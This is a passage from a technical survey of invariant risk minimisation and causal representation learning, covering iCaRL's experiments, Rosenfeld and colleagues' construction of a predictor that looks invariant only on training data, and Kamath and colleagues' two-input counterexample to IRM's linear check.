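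With only one cause, there is no pair to find, so Lu and colleagues use an existing algorithm that reconstructs the causal graph around the label. They also offer a faster method for cases where the hidden variables are independent given the label and environment. It considers each hidden variable separately, which leaves ten possible graphs of that variable, the label and the environment. Independence tests alone can identify six of them. In the three-variable example, $X_2$ is independent of the environment given $Y$, which shows that it is an effect. But the environment changes both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$, so independence tests can't determine the causal direction between $X_1$ and $Y$. For such cases, Lu and colleagues use a heuristic that compares how well each direction's conditional distribution agrees across environments.

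Even if the search finds the right variable, an unobserved confounder can make the best predictor differ between environments. Let $U$ have variance 1, let $Z_1 = U$ plus noise whose variance $s^2$ depends on the environment, and let $Y = Z_1 + U$ plus noise. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $Z_1$ is $1 + 1/(1 + s^2)$, which is 1.5 when $s^2 = 1$ and 1.2 when $s^2 = 4$, although the environment changes neither $U$ nor the rule for $Y$. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) describes this failure in general terms for text and image classifiers, where a predictor learned in training does not transfer and the data do not determine the causal effect of the input on the label without further assumptions.

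### A regression in which the label has no noise

Lu and colleagues first tested iCaRL on a version of the three-variable example. They set $X_1$ to have variance 1, made $Y$ exactly equal to $X_1$, and added noise to $Y$ to obtain $X_2$. The standard deviation of this noise was 0.2 and 2 in the two training environments and 100 in the test environment, with 1,000 samples from each. The learner saw $X_1$ and $X_2$ directly, a linear mixture of them, or the output of a random neural network applied to them. These are the mean squared errors in the test environment, averaged over ten runs:

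| Method | Direct | Linear mixing | Nonlinear mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 220.79 ± 229.97 |
| IRM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 149.60 ± 104.85 |
| IRM game with learned representation | 1.07 | 1.05 | 170.46 ± 125.62 |
| iCaRL | 1.00 | 1.01 | 28.16 ± 2.54 |

With nonlinear mixing, iCaRL's error is less than a fifth of IRM's and varies far less between runs. Identifiability seems to matter, because with an ordinary VAE in the first phase, the error rose to 1,175 and the second phase usually selected either all the hidden variables or none.

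$Y$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in every environment, so always predicting 0 gives an error of 1.00. iCaRL does no better than this in the two easy cases, and its error is about 28 times as large in the nonlinear one. Lu and colleagues call iCaRL's results in the easy cases comparable to those of ordinary training and IRM, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 1.00 for iCaRL and 0.00 for the other two. They suggest that allowing an arbitrary transformation of each hidden variable turns a linear problem into a nonlinear one. iCaRL's training error in the easy cases was only 0.01, so the large error arose in the new environment.

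The missing noise favours ordinary training in the easy cases, because $X_1$ determines $Y$ exactly. $X_2$ then adds nothing, and least squares gives it a weight of zero. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a method can ignore a spurious feature that helps prediction in training. With nonlinear mixing, the difficulty is probably extrapolation, because the test inputs lie far outside the range on which the networks learned to recover $X_1$. The setup also violates iCaRL's assumptions, because only one value of $X_1$ is possible given $Y$, so the prior has no density of the required form.

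In a second experiment, the label had two causes, and there were 1,000 samples from each of four environments. The experiment tested only whether the models could recover the hidden variables. NF-iVAE recovered them, while an ordinary VAE, iVAE and another identifiable model did not. This is better evidence for the non-factorised prior than the regression is, although it involved just two hidden variables.

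### The image results

iCaRL did better on images. Lu and colleagues used Colored MNIST, Colored Fashion MNIST (a version with pictures of clothing and footwear) and VLCS (photographs in five classes from four sources). For VLCS, they trained on three sources, tested on the fourth and averaged the results over the choices of test source.

| Test accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST | VLCS |
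|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 77.4 ± 0.3 |
| IRM | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 78.1 ± 0.0 |
| iCaRL | 68.8 ± 1.5 | 73.6 ± 0.6 | 81.8 ± 0.6 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 71.4 ± 0.7 | 74.7 ± 0.5 | – |

iCaRL came within 3 points of the greyscale models on both coloured datasets, without using test data to choose its settings. On Colored MNIST its lead over IRM depends on which IRM result one takes, since Arjovsky and colleagues had reported 66.9%. On VLCS it was about 3 points ahead of the best of the nine other methods.

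Lu and colleagues also changed one recovered variable at a time and decoded the result. Changing a variable that the second phase had marked as a cause altered the digit's shape but not its colour, while changing a non-cause altered only the colour. They found that the variables their method recovered agreed more closely between training runs than those recovered by other models. This agreement shows that the method is stable, but not that it recovers the correct variables, since it could make the same mistake in every run.

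The theorems can't explain these results, because the datasets have too few combinations of label and environment. For the coloured images, Lu and colleagues used ten hidden variables, with 20 statistics for the individual variables and 45 from the neural network. Theorem 1 requires 66 combinations in this case, but two labels and two training environments provide only four. For VLCS, 50 hidden variables require at least 101 combinations, but five classes in three training sources provide only 15. A continuous label can supply many more combinations, perhaps even within a single environment. iCaRL's image classification results are evidence that the procedure can work, but they don't support the theory's explanation of why.

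### Later work with weaker assumptions

Researchers have since relaxed several of these assumptions, though often to recover hidden variables rather than to predict a label. The number of environments needed remains a common obstacle. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) notes that an iVAE-style proof needs $2n + 1$ environments for $n$ Gaussian hidden variables, or 21 for ten variables, and calls this suboptimal. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) addresses learning from few environments and finite samples when the hidden variables are linearly related, even without knowing which variables each environment changes. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) does not require observing $u$, but recovering hidden variables this way does not reveal which of them cause the label.

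Other results drop the exponential-family prior. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) make no parametric assumptions about the hidden variables or the mixing. If the causal influences change enough between environments and the graph is sparse, they can recover the moralised graph, which drops the arrows' directions and links any two variables that share an effect. This is not enough for invariant prediction because, if the label is one of the variables, its neighbours in the moralised graph include its effects and their other causes. Earlier work required at least $2n + m + 1$ environments to recover even the undirected graph, where $n$ is the number of variables and $m$ the number of edges, so ten variables in a chain would need 30. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) also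 recovers the directions, but needs even more environments.

A dataset may also contain only some of the necessary changes. *Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models* (2024) gives a precise condition for distribution shifts to identify the hidden variables, and shows that part of the model is still identifiable when only some shifts meet it. This partial result suits invariant prediction better than a theorem that identifies either all the variables or none, since a predictor needs only the causes of one label.

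Chen and colleagues avoid score matching by using many prediction tasks on the same inputs. They train a shared network with a separate linear last layer for each task. With $n$ hidden variables and $n$ tasks whose true coefficients are linearly independent, the network recovers the hidden variables up to an invertible linear transformation. They then fit a linear causal model, which recovers the variables up to order and scale. The likelihood of this model has an exact formula, and the method needs no label to infer the hidden variables of a new input. The tasks must depend on the hidden variables in different ways, whereas IRM assumes a single label with the same causes in every environment.

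The causal graph itself may be uncertain. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider three possible structures, each with a different condition on the features $\Phi(X)$. The first requires $\Phi(X)$ to be independent of the environment, the second requires this independence given the label, and the third requires the label to be independent of the environment given $\Phi(X)$. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard useful information, so their method measures violations of all three with kernels and learns to put most weight on the condition that an accurate representation can satisfy. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on three image benchmarks, including VLCS. However, the correct feature $X_1$ in the original three-variable example violates all three conditions, because both its variance and the noise in $Y$ change with the environment.

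### How much identification prediction needs

A robust predictor may not need the true causal variables at all. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, study hidden variables $Z$ that influence a label through a function $f$, while the learner sees only $X = g(Z)$. They prove that if environments can set all the hidden variables to any values, the composition $f \circ g^{-1}$ is the only predictor with the lowest worst-case risk on the possible inputs. But for any invertible function $\Psi$,

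$$f \circ g^{-1} = (f \circ \Psi^{-1}) \circ (\Psi \circ g^{-1}),$$

so $\Psi(Z)$ supports the same predictor as $Z$. Invariance therefore can't identify the hidden variables without further assumptions, and requiring $f$ to be linear doesn't solve this. For prediction the ambiguity is harmless. iCaRL thus solves a harder problem than it has to, although the uniqueness result relies on a far richer set of environments than any training set contains.

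Partial identification can be enough to predict what happens in new conditions. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) considers perturbations, such as experimental treatments, that add a vector to the hidden variables. Recovering these variables up to a rotation or reflection is enough to predict the effect of an unseen perturbation if that perturbation is a linear combination of those seen in training (relative to a reference condition). The result is about predicting the distribution of the observations rather than a label, but it makes explicit which new environments the training data cover.

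A few labelled examples from the new environment can also replace some causal knowledge. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) analyse linear regression with several candidate sets of features, any of which might be invariant. One set might contain only the causes of a disease, and another might add a symptom whose relation to the disease may have changed. With enough training data and a limited shift in the inputs, the learner can find the best set if that set's risk in the new environment is lower than every other set's by a margin of order $\log M / n$, where $M$ is the number of candidate sets and $n$ the number of labelled examples from the new environment. Below that margin, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better set, even with unlimited training data. Large causal shifts widen the margins,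 so incomplete causal knowledge is most useful when the new environment differs greatly from the old ones.

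## The view that invariance objectives do not improve on ordinary training

A learner that knew the causal variables would know which features to keep in any environment, but an invariance penalty only tests features on the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that in nonlinear problems, training with such a penalty is no better than ordinary training. Their Theorem 6.1 constructs a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but relies on spurious features in most new environments.

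### A predictor that changes outside the training data

The data model is the same as for their linear threshold. A label $y = \pm 1$ generates $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ and $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$. Both are Gaussian, with means $y\mu_c$ and $y\mu_e$ and variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, and only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change between environments. The input is again $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, but the mixing function $f$ can now be any injective function, linear or not, so some representation could recover the features exactly. There are $E$ training environments with unlimited data, and the simplified version of the theorem sets $\sigma_e = 1$.

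The ideal predictor uses $z_c$ alone, with log-odds $\beta_c^\top z_c + \beta_0$. Ordinary training adds a term $\beta_{ERM}^\top z_e$ for the spurious features. The constructed predictor switches between these two. Choose a number $\epsilon > 1$, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the union of the balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ around every training mean $\mu_e$ and its mirror image $-\mu_e$. The representation is

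$$\Phi(x) = \begin{cases} (z_c,\, 0) & \text{if } z_e \in \mathcal{B}, \\ (z_c,\, z_e) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and a single linear last layer applies $\beta_c$ to the first part, $\beta_{ERM}$ to the second, and adds $\beta_0$. Inside the balls the second part is zero, which leaves the ideal predictor. Outside them the predictor is the one from ordinary training.

In high dimensions, nearly all training examples fall inside the balls. The squared distance between an example's spurious features and their mean is a sum of $d_e$ squared standard Gaussians. It averages $d_e$ and rarely strays far from that, so the fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

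$$p = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\, d_e \min\{\epsilon - 1,\, (\epsilon-1)^2\}\right).$$

The IRMv1-style penalty is even smaller. The gradient of the risk with respect to the spurious weights averages the error in the predicted probability times the spurious features that $\Phi$ outputs. Those features are zero inside the balls. Outside, the error is at most 1, so the gradient is at most $p$ times the typical size of $z_e$ there. Squaring gives a penalty of order $p^2(d_e + \|\mu_e\|^2)$. (The proof takes the gradient for the invariant weights to be zero. This isn't exact outside the balls, but its square is also of order $p^2$.)

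Now take a new environment whose mean $\mu'$ is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, for some $\delta > 0$. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that at most a fraction

$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\, e^{-\delta^2}$$

of its examples fall inside the balls. On all the others, the predictor does what ordinary training would have done.

The predictor from ordinary training fails badly if the correlations reverse. For a positive example in the new environment, the predictor's log-odds are Gaussian with mean $2\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2 + \beta_{ERM}^\top\mu' + \beta_0$. Reversed correlations make the middle term negative. If this moves the mean to two standard deviations below zero, the predictor misclassifies about 97.7% of positive examples, and the same argument applies to negative examples. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound of $0.975 - q$ on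 the error. It assumes that $\mu'$ is a large enough negative combination of the training means, and that the spurious part of the ERM predictor is reasonably well aligned with the best one in each training environment.

However, exactly reversing a training environment does no harm. If $\mu' = -\mu_1$, the new examples fall in the ball around $-\mu_1$, where the predictor ignores spurious features. The predictor fails only when the correlations are reversed and the new examples also fall outside all such balls.

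### The bound in numbers

Suppose there are 1,000 spurious features and 2,000 training environments, about twice as many environments as the linear threshold requires. Let the means vary around a common centre with standard deviation 1 in each direction. Each mean then has a squared length of about 1,000, and two means typically lie about 44.7 apart. With $\epsilon = 1.5$, the balls have radius 38.7, while a typical example lies 31.6 from its own mean.

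The fraction of training examples outside the balls is then at most $e^{-31.25}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{-14}$. With the constants from the proof, the penalty on the spurious weights is at most about $10^{-23}$. Even with a $\lambda$ of a trillion, the weighted penalty would be at most about $10^{-11}$.

With $\delta = 4$, the new environment's mean must be at least 165 from every training mean and mirror image, and $q$ is about 0.00006. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error exceeds 97.4%.

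The required distance is much smaller than 165, which would make the new environment very unusual. The published proof takes the standard deviation of the noise along any one direction to be $\sqrt{d_e}$, about 31.6 here, when it is 1. (The proof also misapplies a tail formula, which makes $q$ too small, but the two errors offset each other and the stated $q$ remains valid for $d_e \ge 2$.) With the correct value, a mean at distance 45 is 6.3 standard deviations from the nearest ball, so the chance of landing in any of the 4,000 balls is below one in a million. The predictor can therefore revert to ordinary training in environments that differ from the training ones about as much as those differ from each other.

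### Covering the space of environments

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that, in nonlinear problems too, each new environment would remove one degree of freedom until only the invariant representation remained. Rosenfeld and colleagues reject this intuition. In their construction, a new environment further constrains the representation only inside two more balls.

They conclude that a guarantee requires training environments that approximately cover the space of possible ones. Every new environment would then resemble a training environment, and they expect ordinary training or robust optimisation to do just as well as invariance objectives. This is persuasive for robust optimisation, which minimises the largest training risk, but less so for ordinary training, which can accept a high risk in a rare environment to improve the average. Coverage is also infeasible in high dimensions. If the means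 could lie anywhere in a region with twice the radius of one ball, covering that region would take at least $2^{1000}$ balls in the numerical case.

The predictor's behaviour in training and in new environments doesn't depend on the objective, so extending the argument to another objective only requires checking that the new penalty is small. Risk extrapolation, for example, penalises the variance of the risk across environments. The ideal predictor has the same error rate everywhere, and the constructed predictor differs from it on at most a fraction $p$ of training examples, so the variance of the constructed predictor's error rates is at most $p^2/4$. The proof also works for non-Gaussian features that concentrate tightly enough around their mean.

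Other theoretical work supports parts of the sceptical view. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested in slides that the right assumptions might reduce the number of environments needed in linear problems to the order of $\sqrt{d_e}$ or $\log d_e$. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) adds structure to a linear problem so that a different method needs few environments, and proves that ordinary training and IRM still need a number proportional to the spurious dimension. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues show in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) that linear classification needs stronger assumptions than linear regression, including overlap between the features seen in training and testing. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) concludes that IRM often does no better than ordinary training and works best with linear causal relations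 and sufficiently varied environments.

### Whether training would find this predictor

Theorem 6.1 proves that a bad predictor exists, but not that training finds it. In the numerical case, the objective barely pushes training towards it. Using spurious features outside the balls might lower the risk by order $p$, while raising the penalty by order $\lambda p^2$ times the squared size of the features. The bad predictor can therefore have the lower objective value unless $\lambda$ is in the billions. But the difference is only around $10^{-14}$, far below the rounding error of the single-precision arithmetic commonly used to train networks.

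With finite data, the good and bad predictors may not differ on any training example. In a training set of a billion examples, the chance that at least one falls outside the balls is about 0.003%. If none does, the two predictors give identical outputs on the whole dataset, and any objective computed from it has the same value for both. A trained network's behaviour on other inputs then depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the training algorithm, none of which appear in the theorem.

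This also makes the argument less specific to IRM than it seems. One could take any predictor, however it was trained, and change its behaviour outside the balls. Even the value of an objective that measured the distance to the ideal predictor on the training distribution would barely change. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for unrestricted representations, but it doesn't show that IRM and ordinary training produce the same networks. The slides go further and conclude that there is no reason to believe IRM recovers more useful features than ordinary training, which doesn't follow from the existence of one bad solution.

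IRMv1 beat ordinary training by about 50 percentage points on the coloured digits, which is a counterexample to the claim that IRM never improves on ordinary training. But this experiment doesn't test the situation in the theorem, because it has no unfamiliar region in which a network could switch to using colour. The test environment contains red and green digits, as the training environments do, only in different proportions.

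Training can end at a non-invariant predictor when the objective is clearly lower there. Huh and Baidya followed gradient descent on a small linear regression with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. Their objective, a relaxed version of IRMv1, had two local optima, and the non-invariant one had the lower training loss. Some runs first approached the invariant solutions, but all eventually reached the non-invariant one. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also concludes that IRMv1 overfits to spurious features and doesn't reliably achieve invariance. These failures don't require elaborate switching between regions, as the predictor in Theorem 6.1 does, so they are probably a better guide to what goes wrong in practice.

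### Whether a nonlinear last layer would rule it out

The theorem concerns a soft penalty, which allows small violations of invariance. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose it because the exact constraint is hard to analyse for nonlinear representations. With unlimited data, exact full invariance would rule out their predictor. This is because the probability of the label given $(z_c, z_e)$ depends on $\mu_e$ outside the balls, so no single last layer is optimal in every environment.

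A penalty with a larger class $\mathcal{W}$ of last layers would still hardly notice. Inside the balls, the last layer is already optimal among all functions. The balls come in mirror-image pairs, so knowing that an example lies inside them reveals nothing about its label. The whole violation therefore comes from the fraction $p$ of examples outside. The size of various penalties follows from this:

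| Penalty | Order of magnitude | In the numerical case |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient for a linear last layer | $p^2(d_e + \Vert\mu_e\Vert^2)$ | below about $10^{-23}$ |
| Excess risk against all functions (squared loss, labels 0 and 1) | at most $p$ | below $3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Gap between environment-agnostic and environment-aware predictors | at most $p \log 2$ | below $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
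| Kernel penalty (kernel values at most 1, labels 0 and 1) | at most $p^2$ | below $10^{-27}$ |

The kernel penalty is of order $p^2$ because it averages over pairs of examples, and a pair contributes only if both lie outside the balls. All of these values are too small to influence training.

Even the exact constraint with unlimited data isn't enough if $\Phi$ can be any function. Suppose there is one spurious feature with variance 1, two training environments with means 1 and 2, and equally common labels. Two environments exceed the linear threshold, so no linear representation that uses $z_e$ passes. But a nonlinear representation can cut $z_e$ into pieces. Let a new feature $s$ be $+1$ when $z_e$ lies in a narrow interval around 1, or in an interval around $-2$ that is 11.2% as wide. Let it be $-1$ in the mirror-image intervals around $-1$ and 2, and 0 everywhere else. In an environment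 with mean $\mu$, the odds of a positive label when $s = 1$ are

$$\frac{\varphi(1-\mu) + 0.112\,\varphi(2+\mu)}{\varphi(1+\mu) + 0.112\,\varphi(2-\mu)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density.

| Environment | Probability of a positive label when $s = 1$ |
|---|---|
| Training, $\mu = 1$ | 83% |
| Training, $\mu = 2$ | 83% |
| New, $\mu = 4$ | 42% |
| New, $\mu = -1$ | 17% |

A slight adjustment to the widths can make the two training probabilities exactly equal. When $s = 0$, symmetry makes both labels equally likely in every environment. The feature is therefore fully invariant in training, and adding it to $z_c$ makes the predictions more accurate. Allowing a nonlinear $\mathcal{W}$ doesn't exclude it, because the best last layer on $(z_c, s)$ is linear and the same in both environments. Adding any finite number of environments doesn't solve the problem either, because by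 a theorem of Lyapunov one can always divide a continuous feature into pieces whose probabilities match under finitely many continuous distributions.

This trick needs a feature that can be divided as finely as necessary. In his thesis, Arjovsky considers a case where that is impossible, in which a binary label has a discrete cause and a binary effect, and any invertible function may mix the two. He proves that for almost any two environments that differ in how reliably the effect follows the label, the most accurate fully invariant representation recovers the cause and discards the effect. The coloured digits belong to this family, because colour has only two values. The proof relies on full invariance and doesn't cover the linear check. A larger $\mathcal{W}$ can therefore help when the spurious features are simple, but it can't compensate for a representation that is free to divide continuous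 ones.

### Limiting the representation

In Theorem 6.1, the spurious part of the representation's output jumps from zero to $z_e$ at the surface of each ball. The outputs of neural networks usually change more gradually, so requiring smoothness might exclude the construction. Toyota and Fukumizu prove a positive result for continuous representations and last layers, under the exact constraint and further assumptions.

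Smoothness alone gives little protection against the soft-penalty version in high dimensions. In the numerical case, almost all training examples lie within 38.7 of their own mean. If a new environment's mean is 45 away from every training mean and mirror image, its typical examples lie at least 55 away from all of them. A representation could therefore introduce the spurious features gradually as the distance from these points grows from 39 to 48. It would still match the ideal predictor on nearly all training data and the ordinarily trained predictor on nearly all the new data.

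Limiting the complexity of $\Phi$ is more promising, and Rosenfeld's slides suggest it as a possible way to improve on ordinary training. The construction has to store the centre of a ball for every environment, with one number for each spurious feature, whereas the ideal representation doesn't need to store any centres. A representation with a fixed number of parameters can't keep storing new centres as environments accumulate. This fits the nonlinear theorem in Arjovsky's thesis, which assumes a class of predictors with a fixed number of parameters and requires more environments than that number divided by the number of features. That requirement is severe for large networks. Even a modest network could store the centres in the numerical case, which take about two million numbers (the mirror images need no extra storage).

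Ordinary training can also limit complexity, and Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, suggest that this may be enough. They bound the error in unseen environments in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels. They conjecture that a method's success in unseen environments depends mainly on how it balances training error against complexity. They recommend regularised ordinary training, choosing the regularisation strength by leaving out one training environment at a time.

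But a spurious feature can be just as simple as an invariant one. In the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, ordinary training with a penalty on the squared coefficients gives $X_2$ at least twice the weight of $X_1$, however strong the penalty. The penalty shrinks both coefficients but does not remove the one on $X_2$, which fails in new environments, whereas the IRM constraint selects only $X_1$ using the same two training environments.

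## Does the linear check let non-invariant predictors through?

The linear check singled out $X_1$ in the three-variable example, but in other problems it accepts predictors that rely on a spurious feature. Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor in a problem with only two binary inputs. It passes the check in every environment, has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, and depends on the spurious input more than a predictor from ordinary training does.

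The error can only go in one direction. Write $\mathcal{I}$ for the set of fully invariant predictors and $\mathcal{I}_{lin}$ for the set that passes the linear check. Then

$$\mathcal{I} \subseteq \mathcal{I}_{lin}.$$

This is because rescaling a last layer gives another last layer, which full invariance already covers. The same argument applies to any class of last layers that allows rescaling, so the scalar check is the weakest of these checks. It matters which extra predictors $\mathcal{I}_{lin}$ contains and whether training selects one of them.

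### Two binary inputs

The problem is Colored MNIST without the image recognition. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $X_1$, which stands for the digit's shape, equals $Y$ except that its sign flips with probability $\alpha$ (the label noise). $X_2$, which stands for the colour, equals $Y$ except that its sign flips with probability $\beta_e$ (the colour noise). Only $\beta_e$ changes between environments.

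With squared loss, the only fully invariant predictors are zero and $(1-2\alpha)X_1$. A representation can only sort the four possible inputs into groups, and there are 15 possible groups. Kamath and colleagues computed the average label in each group and found that it is independent of the colour noise in only five. These five combine into three representations: one that puts all inputs together, one that separates them by $X_1$, and one that separates them by whether $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree. The first and third give an average label of zero for every input, so they both yield the zero predictor, and the second yields $(1-2\alpha)X_1$. Any two environments with different colour noise are enough to rule out all other predictors.

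The linear check leaves more. Let $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$ be the correlations of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with the label, and consider predictors of the form $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. The condition $\mathbb{E}_e[(f-Y)f] = 0$ becomes

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2.$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for another gives $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, the solutions are the two fully invariant predictors. Otherwise $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, and substituting this back gives two more:

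$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

(Kamath and colleagues first found these predictors numerically and credit Léon Bottou with the derivation.)

Take label noise of 0.1 and training environments with colour noise of 0.2 and 0.25. Full invariance selects $0.8X_1$. The linear check also accepts $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$, which outputs $\pm0.9557$ when the two inputs agree and $\pm0.2943$ when they disagree. These are its statistics in the two environments:

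| | Colour noise 0.2 | Colour noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples where the inputs agree | 74% | 70% |
| Average label when $f = 0.9557$ | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Average label when $f = 0.2943$ | 0.385 | 0.500 |
| $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ | 0.698 | 0.665 |
| $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ | 0.698 | 0.665 |
| $\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)f]$ | 0 | 0 |
| Excess risk against all functions | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| $\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)f^3]$ | 0.006 | 0.015 |

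The average label at a given output changes with the environment, so the predictor is not fully invariant. It passes the linear check because its errors cancel when each is multiplied by the output's size and frequency. In the first environment, its large outputs are 0.010 too high and its small ones 0.090 too low, and both products have size 0.0069, with opposite signs.

The excess risk, which is the penalty for full invariance under squared loss, is small but not zero. Adding the test function $f^3$ is also enough to reject the predictor, because cubing shrinks the small outputs far more than the large ones and the errors no longer cancel. Adding an intercept, which was enough to reject the earlier predictor with outputs 1 and 2, has no effect here because the errors at positive and negative outputs are equal in size and opposite in sign. Adding $f^2$ has no effect for the same reason.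 Among predictors of the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, only zero and $0.8X_1$ pass the check with both $f$ and $f^3$, so two test functions are enough for full invariance. This depends on the output having only two possible sizes, and a neural network's output can have many more.

### Why the training loss selects the wrong predictor

In this problem, the training loss favours one of the predictors that the linear check wrongly accepts, although Arjovsky and colleagues expected it to rule such predictors out. The table gives half the mean squared error of each predictor in the two training environments and in a test environment where the colour usually has the wrong sign.

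| Predictor | Colour noise 0.2 | Colour noise 0.25 | Colour noise 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: $0.692X_1 + 0.246X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full invariance: $0.8X_1$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear check: $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(For ordinary training in the last column, Kamath and colleagues print 0.28, which corresponds to colour noise of 0.8. The ranking is the same.)

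Exact IRM with a linear last layer therefore does worse than ordinary training in the reversed environment. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ in IRMv1 doesn't help, because the solution moves smoothly from the ordinary predictor to the one that passes the linear check, and its weight on colour rises from 0.246 to 0.331. If the penalty is the excess risk instead, $0.8X_1$ has a better objective value than the linear solution once $\lambda$ exceeds about 5.4.

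All three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$, so they classify 90% of examples correctly in every environment, but their confidence is wrong. In the reversed environment, the linear solution is most confident when shape and colour agree, which is when the two labels are equally likely. Huh and Baidya likewise point out that in Colored MNIST generally, accuracy can't be used to detect reliance on colour as long as shape has the larger weight.

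### Why more environments do not help

In the linear problems of Rosenfeld and colleagues, additional environments eventually ruled out every false predictor. Here they rule out none. The colour noise enters the probability of each example linearly, so for any fixed predictor the quantity in the check has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_e[(f-Y)f] = F + \beta_e G,$$

where $F$ and $G$ don't depend on the environment. If this is zero at two values of $\beta_e$, then $F$ and $G$ are both zero, and the predictor passes at every other value too. For $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$, both $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ equal $0.5 + 0.331\,b_e$, whatever $b_e$ is. The predictor is thus linearly invariant across all environments, seen and unseen, while its loss more than doubles.

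More environments can only change which of the accepted predictors has the lowest average loss. The false predictor has loss $0.25 - 0.165\,b_e$, which is below the 0.18 loss of $0.8X_1$ when the colour noise is below about 0.29. Exact linear IRM therefore selects the false predictor whenever the average colour noise in training is below about 0.29, even with infinitely many environments. It selects $0.8X_1$ if the average is between 0.29 and 0.71, and the solution with a negative weight on colour if the average is higher.

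This doesn't contradict the linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, which assumes additive noise that is independent of the label's causes. Kamath and colleagues point out that flipping a sign is not this kind of noise.

### When the false predictors exist

The square root in the formula for $w_2$ is real only if $a^2 > 1/2$, so label noise must be below about 14.6% (or above 85.4%, where $X_1$ is reliably wrong). So the linear check fails in this problem only when the invariant feature is a good predictor. The original Colored MNIST has label noise of 25%, so $a = 0.5$ and the extra solutions don't exist. This noise level made the original experiment a favourable test, although Arjovsky and colleagues had no reason to know this.

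Logistic loss has the same problem at lower label noise, below about 7.7%. With label noise of 0.05 and colour noise of 0.1 and 0.2, the fully invariant predictor outputs $\pm2.94$. Another predictor, which outputs $\pm4.98$ when the inputs agree and $\pm0.90$ when they disagree, also passes the linear check and has lower loss whenever the colour noise is below 0.25.

The failure also occurs with non-binary inputs. Huh and Baidya found the same pair of false solutions in a linear regression on angles, where one input matches the label's angle with a fixed probability $p$ and is otherwise random. Their formula is identical, with $p$ in place of $a$. They used $p = 0.75$, just above the limit of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$, and one of the false solutions again had a lower training loss than the invariant one.

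### The same problem with real networks

Kamath and colleagues repeated the Colored MNIST experiment to see whether neural networks would show the predicted failure. They trained 100 networks per method, with random settings and data splits, using the original fully connected architecture and squared loss. With the original noise levels, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. But with label noise of 0.1 and colour noise of 0.2 and 0.25, the two methods did about equally well.

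IRMv1 didn't do worse than ordinary training, although the exact calculation predicts that it would. The calculation assumes that the network can read every digit perfectly and that training finds the best solution, and neither holds in practice. Kamath and colleagues also tried a network that processes the greyscale digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-input problem. IRMv1's disadvantage was more visible there, especially when they made colour the invariant feature and shape the spurious one. The disadvantage was generally harder to see with logistic loss.

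The rerun supports the claim that IRMv1's success on Colored MNIST depends on the noise level, but it is weaker evidence that IRMv1 does harm in trained networks.

### Comparing environments directly

The two-input problem illustrates Huh and Baidya's objection that restricting the test functions breaks the link between environments. The linear check only requires $\mathbb{E}_e[fY] = \mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$ within each environment. Both sides are 0.698 in one environment and 0.665 in the other, so the predictor passes even though the values differ between environments.

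Their alternative is called MRI, for "mirror reflected IRM". IRM asks how the risk responds to small changes in the prediction, while MRI asks how it responds to small changes in the label, and requires the response to be the same in all environments. For squared and logistic loss, this means that

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X) \mid Y]$$

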